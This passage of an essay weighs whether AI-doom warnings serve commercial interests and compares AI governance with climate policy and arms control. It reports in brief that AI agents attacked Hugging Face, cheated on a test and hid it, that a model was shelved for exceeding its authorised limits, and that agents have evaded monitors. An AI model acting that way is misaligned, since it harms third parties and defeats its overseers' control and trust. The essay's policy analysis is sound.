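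Another benefit is recruitment. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who advises OpenAI, told the Associated Press that leading laboratories are tempted to talk of doom because it helps them hire "certain types of folks". An engineer who thinks AI will decide humanity's fate has a strong reason to work at a laboratory that is building it.

The third is regulation. Suppose the government required every developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford this, but a start-up with $5 million would have to close. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with models that anyone can download.

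Each of these mechanisms is plausible, but evidence that the warnings cause the benefits is thin. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument into three claims: that an effect such as more investment has occurred, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it distracts people from present harms. The paper gives a simpler explanation for the investment. ChatGPT impressed people, which brought in money and also made them worry about where such systems might lead. Investment and worry would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

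Advertising AI through warnings also carries a risk for the companies. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the September warnings. A few days of trading is weak evidence about the long term, but the fall doesn't suggest that investors welcomed the warnings. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes the executives at their word and argues for an outcome that none of them can want. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced development, which goes much further than the slowdown that the companies' leaders endorsed.

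The companies' record on regulation is mixed too. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have spared small developers, so it would not have protected OpenAI from their competition. OpenAI's opposition is hard to explain if large companies welcome any safety rules, though they might still welcome rules they had helped to write.

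Some companies have also given up time and sales. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. Reuters reported that in September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company that only wanted to sound dangerous could have issued the warning and released the model anyway.

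These pauses are better evidence that OpenAI took particular faults seriously than that it fears extinction. After its agents had broken into another company's computers, it had ordinary legal reasons to be careful. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the theory that calls for a slower pace come from a wish to escape the enormous spending on a race that nobody can win. That could explain why executives want everyone to slow down together, but it explains a pause by one company less well, since its rivals can carry on.

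### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

Commercial interests don't explain all warnings about AI. According to Fortune, Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He probably wouldn't have needed to leave if his warnings had been good for Google. Coxon gave up part of his pay by resigning before his equity had vested, according to NDTV. Most respondents to AI Impacts' surveys were people who had published research on AI, and three of the highest estimates in the Swedish newspaper poll came from mathematics professors in Gothenburg.

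People outside the companies also have motives. A professor may gain attention or funding from a frightening prediction. But giving a warning is also risky. *Crying wolf* reports a series of studies in which people expected that if they warned of a danger and nothing happened, others would think them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources. AI researchers, local policymakers and legal experts shared this expectation. People were more reluctant to speak when the danger was speculative and nobody else was warning about it. This reluctance would lead to too few early warnings, then many once someone had gone first, which resembles what happened after Coxon's post.

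Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when the effective altruism movement was developing many of these fears. He told Broad and Metz that too many people now interpret every event to fit a story they have told for over a decade. If he is right, their beliefs are sincere and predate the money, which counts against the commercial explanation. It would also mean that their alarm about the incidents of 2026 comes partly from what they already believed.

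Academics disagree with each other, so independence from AI companies doesn't settle the question. Hattiangadi and her colleagues have no more obvious a stake in those companies than the mathematicians in Gothenburg do.

### What a motive can and cannot settle

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word. If Altman says that an unreleased model is frighteningly capable, and nobody outside the company can test it, his interest in impressing investors is a good reason to doubt him. His motive matters much less when he gives an argument or evidence that others can check.

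Most AI warnings combine claims that outsiders can check with personal testimony. Outsiders can examine Carlsmith's premises one by one, and METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hubinger's 10% is mostly testimony, so the weight it deserves depends partly on his position at Anthropic. He has seen more of the systems than most people, which makes his testimony more credible, but his employer makes money from them, which is a reason for caution.

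Guessing at motives also rarely leads to a single conclusion. Breakthrough Journal points out that some people take the developers' alarm as proof of danger, while others see it as a commercial plot. The editors are sceptical about doom but complain that "psychodramas and corporate conspiracies" have distracted people from examining the risk. Sceptics of AI risk can have commercial motives too, since companies and investors would earn more if governments left AI alone.

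According to Harlan, President Trump used a related argument against both sets of warnings, dismissing fears about AI by saying they came from the same people who had said climate change would end the world. The two groups are not identical, and even if they were, the planet's warming would not depend on who had pointed it out. The remark also suggests that the two causes may be linked politically, because a politician who teaches voters to distrust experts on one danger makes it easier to dismiss experts on the other.

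### Why unfamiliar dangers cause more fear

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, explained the alarm to Broad and Metz without reference to anyone's interests. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he said. People think flying is more dangerous than driving, although it is safer, because they drive more often. AI causes great social concern because it seems to them neither understood nor under control.

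Researchers have studied these reactions since the 1970s by asking people to rate hazards on many qualities, such as how new or deadly they are. The ratings tend to fall into two groups, one about how much dread a hazard causes and the other about how well people and scientists understand it. *Credible Threat* found this pattern for both the coronavirus and climate change. In both cases, people who felt more threatened were more willing for the government to fund research to reduce the risk, even after the researchers accounted for politics and moral views. People's feelings about a danger can therefore affect how governments respond to it.

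Climate change alarms people less than it once did. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Harlan that people come to see gradual changes as normal, and that most don't want to think about the climate all the time. He added that an AI disaster could also be gradual, if people automated one process after another and something then went wrong. On Hammitt's account, such a disaster would cause less fear than a sudden one because people would have time to get used to it.

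His account fits the reaction to Coxon's post better than it fits the polls. In 2024 most Britons didn't think of AI when asked about extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI was more likely to cause familiar problems, such as misinformation and job losses, than extinction. This suggests that novelty and lack of control aren't enough to make extinction by AI people's greatest fear. A danger may be too unfamiliar to cause much fear until someone describes it vividly or an event makes it easy to imagine.

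His explanation also does not show that the fear is excessive. People can tell from statistics on car and plane deaths that travellers worry too much about flying. No such statistics exist for AI catastrophe, and a lack of experience is sometimes a good reason for caution. Someone in an unfamiliar forest is sensible to avoid all the mushrooms, even though most are harmless and a local would know which to eat.

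## Whether AI can be governed as climate change is

Guterres argued that governments have to work together because the dangers cross borders and no state can remove them alone. "AI does not stop at borders and neither do its risks," he said on 16 September, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for global coordination on AI risks*. This argument doesn't depend on how frightened people are or on whether all three threats are existential, but each step is true of some of the threats and doubtful for others.

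### Which threats need other countries' help

The argument fits climate change best. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from any country warms every country. China, the largest emitter, produces roughly 30% of the world's greenhouse gases, and if it stopped emitting, the other 70% would go on heating the planet. A government that cuts emissions pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, which tempts each government to leave the cuts to others. But countries can do some things alone, such as building sea walls.

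The first step holds for AI's worst dangers. An engineered virus would spread across borders, and an AI agent with internet access can reach computers anywhere. Other harms, such as biased hiring software, are largely for each country to deal with.

The second step is weaker. If Pilz and colleagues are right that about three quarters of the most advanced computing power is in the United States, the US government could halt most work on the strongest systems by itself, at least for a time. Chinese developers would eventually catch up, so a lasting solution needs China too, but that is still an agreement between two governments rather than 193. The others have a good claim in fairness to take part, because a catastrophe would harm them as well, but the two leaders could remove much of the danger without them.

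The argument applies least well to inequality. Governments can change their own taxes, minimum wages and school budgets without other countries' agreement. France and the United States have faced much the same technology and foreign competition since 1980, yet the richest tenth's share of income has risen far more in the United States. A country that reduces poverty at home also keeps most of the benefit, so it has little reason to wait for others.

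Some inequality does cross borders. Poor countries' debts and export markets depend on richer ones, and wealthy people and companies can move money to where taxes are low. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026, after American pressure, they exempted companies based in the United States from its main rules. International cooperation would help but is fragile, and a government that blames inequality at home on a lack of cooperation is mostly making an excuse.

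### What Guterres asked for on AI

In his address of 22 September, Guterres asked the countries leading in AI to share information on new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He asked all the leaders present to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI" (quoted in the Cyprus Mail) and to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

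The first two requests are fairly modest. A company that catches its agents evading a monitor could warn other companies before their agents do the same, and common tests would let one country rely on another's results. In February, Guterres had said that incompatible national rules would "raise costs, weaken safety, and widen divides", according to allAfrica.

Pacing is harder, because somebody has to decide when development is going too fast. The framework would presumably set rules for that decision, and independent overseers would check that developers and governments followed them. Guterres gave no threshold, deadline or penalty. He had been more specific in July about a child safety pledge, which would stop companies from releasing any system that children can use unless it had child-specific tests and independent oversight, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

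At the briefing he also said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). If one of five equally advanced companies stops for six months, the other four carry on, and dangerous systems arrive at about the same time, perhaps from a less careful developer. If nobody can check whether a rival has stopped, even companies that want to pause will hesitate. A pause that covers only one country gives developers elsewhere time to catch up.

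This is a good argument about a race, but a company acting alone can still deal with a fault in its own model. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI kept the public from using a system that had exceeded its authorised limits in tests, whatever its competitors did. Guterres's objection supports a pause that many countries observe and inspectors can verify, though he stopped short of demanding one.

A reporter asked the UN Secretary-General why he didn't use the General Assembly to hold a summit on AI. He replied that there was no time to prepare one, but that a "serious international summit" would make sense at the right moment, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

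### Three scientific panels

Governments find it easier to agree on rules if they first agree on the facts. They have had the IPCC for climate change since 1988. The UN now has a panel on AI, and the G20's expert committee under Joseph Stiglitz wants one on inequality.

| | IPCC | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Proposed inequality panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies founded it in 1988 | The General Assembly created it in 2025 | The Stiglitz committee proposed it in November 2025 |
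| Mandate | Assess the science, effects and possible responses without prescribing policy | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects without prescribing policy | Assess the trends, causes and effects of inequality, and the policies that address it |
| Membership | 195 governments, with hundreds of volunteer scientists as authors | 40 experts who serve as individuals | Independent experts |
| Output | A full assessment every five to seven years, and special reports | An annual report and short briefs | None yet |
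| Governments' control | They approve each summary for policymakers line by line | They appoint the members but don't approve the text | Undecided |

Line-by-line approval makes the IPCC slow and its summaries cautious. But the authors can refuse any change that contradicts the underlying science, and a government that has approved a summary can't easily disown it later. This helps explain why the International Court of Justice could rely on the IPCC's findings in 2025 without hearing a long argument about whether they were true.

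Guterres describes the AI panel as the first "fully independent" global scientific body on the subject (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). It can work much faster than the IPCC because it needs no government's approval. It published its first brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But governments can also ignore it more easily. The Associated Press reports that when the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States, which has the most advanced AI, has therefore never accepted the panel's authority.

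The UN scientific panel released a preliminary report in July that covered seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. Its main message was that policymakers need evidence but may be too late to act by the time it is clear (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee doesn't establish how likely that harm is.

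The panel's September brief concludes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal nobody had given them, which was to cheat on a test, and went to great lengths to hide it. The brief adds that such behaviour might get worse as AI improves, because greater capability reduces mistakes made through ignorance but makes a system with a bad goal better at achieving it (Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*).

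The panel says the attack was not an isolated sign of such goals, but most of the brief's detail comes from one incident. The brief is also not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report, because Bengio has a leading role in both.

The inequality panel has made the least progress. The G20 has not set it up, and in December 2025 the group's presidency passed to the United States, which had boycotted the summit in South Africa and wanted to focus on growth, energy and technology. Willing governments could set up a panel without the G20. It could usefully study which inequalities are growing, since researchers still disagree about that, but it couldn't settle how much inequality is too much, because that is partly a question of justice.

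### Where the comparison with climate change fails

A scientific panel is the easiest part of climate governance to copy for AI. In 1992 governments signed a convention on climate change, and in 2015 they adopted the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target and reports on its progress. A similar agreement on AI would work differently.

| | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Billions of people and businesses in every country | A handful of companies build the most capable systems, mostly in the United States and China |
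| Speed | Warming builds up over decades | New models appear every few months |
| Causes | Scientists agree that greenhouse gases from human activity are responsible | Experts disagree about whether AI would seek power, and why |
| Target | Degrees of warming and tonnes of carbon dioxide | No agreed measure of danger |
| Remedies | Solar and wind power, batteries, electric vehicles | No proven way to control systems more capable than people |
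| Military value | Armies burn fuel, but emissions themselves win no wars | Armies already use AI to choose targets and want better systems |

The small number of producers makes AI easier to regulate than greenhouse gas emissions. Inspectors could visit every leading AI company, whereas emissions come from too many cars and boilers to inspect. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, succeeded partly because a few chemical companies made most of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. But those companies could also develop substitutes, and AI companies have no safe substitute to sell.

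The slowness of climate governance is a strong reason not to use it as a model for AI. The Paris Agreement came 23 years after the 1992 convention. A similar delay for AI, counted from 2026, would last until 2049. The technology changed greatly between 2023, when Tim Miller could describe the best systems as word predictors, and the attack of July 2026.

The lack of a target may be the hardest problem. Scientists can convert tonnes of carbon dioxide into degrees of warming, so a limit on warming translates into a limit on emissions. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Officials can check that number, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with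 fewer calculations, and a small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

Partial success is also worth less for some AI risks than for climate change. Warming slows if half the world's countries cut their emissions. But if nine of ten AI developers refuse to release a model that can help design a pathogen and the tenth lets anyone download one, a terrorist can still use it. Partial restraint is more useful against the risk of a system escaping its developer's control, since each careful company removes one possible source of such an accident.

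International climate agreements have not worked well enough to be an obvious model for governing AI. Governments' pledges still fall far short of the emissions cuts in UNEP's most favourable scenario, and the Paris Agreement has no penalties for missing a target. Nearly every country could sign a similar agreement on AI, and the leading AI companies could still carry on much as before.

### Arms control as a closer model

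Some of these differences suggest that governments should treat AI more like nuclear or biological weapons. In *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight*, Guterres (2023) mentioned the UN's nuclear and aviation agencies alongside the IPCC as possible inspirations for an AI body. In September 2026 he leaned towards the nuclear model. According to the Belarusian news agency BelTA, he told the General Assembly that governments should open channels on AI because of their rivalry, as Cold War opponents had done to prevent catastrophe.

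The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. They later agreed to limit their missiles and to let each other's inspectors count them. Neither side had to trust the other, or agree with it about anything except that a nuclear war would be a disaster. Arms control fits the position of the United States and China on AI better than the Paris Agreement does, because a few powers hold most of the capability and each of the two countries fears that the other will take advantage of its restraint to get ahead.

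The main difficulty with an AI agreement is verifying compliance. Inspectors could count advanced chips, since few companies can make them and they fill large buildings whose electricity use is easy to notice, but the count wouldn't show what the chips were computing. A trained model is also harder to contain than a warhead, because someone can copy the model's file in minutes, whereas a warhead needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Nuclear weapons have few peaceful uses, while the same AI model may help one person find a drug and another make a poison.

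On verification, AI is closer to biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections. An AI treaty without verification could fail in the same way, and it would have the fault that Guterres found in voluntary pauses.

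A current negotiation shows how hard it is to agree on military limits. In 2023 Guterres wanted a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026, after all-night talks, the 128 members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, and the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). Nuclear arms control has also weakened, with the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expiring in February 2026.

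Arms control therefore fits the problem better than climate policy, but governments are no more willing to adopt it. Less ambitious approaches may be easier to start with. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, told reporters that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, outside scrutiny and several layers of protection. Airlines share what they learn from crashes because every airline loses passengers when people are afraid to fly, and AI companies have a similar interest in avoiding another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Lu warned that these practices may not be enough as agents become harder to monitor.

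### How governments responded

According to the Russian technology site CNews, the American representative at the Security Council opposed global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations. Trump called the warnings "a HOAX" in the week of Guterres's briefing and told the Assembly that his country was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

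The United States was willing to talk to China, however. Before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that his government had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 25 September, after the meeting, the United States announced a channel for such incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. The arrangement is close to what Guterres had recommended with his Cold War example, but it leaves out the UN and every other country. It also falls well short of cooperation on testing or pacing, because governments can report incidents without agreeing to prevent them.

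China supported a larger role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the opposing position would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly. In October, China published its "Xiong'an Vision", which calls for AI rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries (Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Both positions suit the countries that hold them, since the leader in AI has the most to lose from common rules and the runner-up gains influence from a forum where developing countries have most of the votes. Sharing models openly, as China proposes, spreads the benefits of AI but also makes dangerous uses harder to stop.

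Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared on 21 September that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". They suggested exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. This proposal is more concrete than anything in Guterres's address. But neither the United States nor China signed, as Excélsior's *Guterres alerta sobre riesgo de fractura global* notes, so the declaration covers few of the AI systems it concerns.

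In late November a committee of the General Assembly voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution supporting the AI panel and the UN's yearly dialogue on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, and Russian reports give 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to the Russian news site 72news, while the United States and the European Union objected. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

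The result does not measure how many countries support governing AI, because many of the Western states that opposed the draft had voted in February to appoint the panel it supports. Russia's deputy ambassador, who is not a neutral source, said that they disliked its passages on sharing technology and helping poorer countries. The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, and it excludes military uses (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). It is therefore mostly about who gets to use AI, and would do little to slow or test the systems that Guterres called runaway.

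Access to AI is also the area where governments have cooperated most readily. By July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-backed network to build AI skills in developing countries, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Many developing countries have had little say in AI governance so far. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major initiatives on it. Developing countries often want more AI sooner rather than a pause, so a framework that only restrained AI would give them little reason to join.
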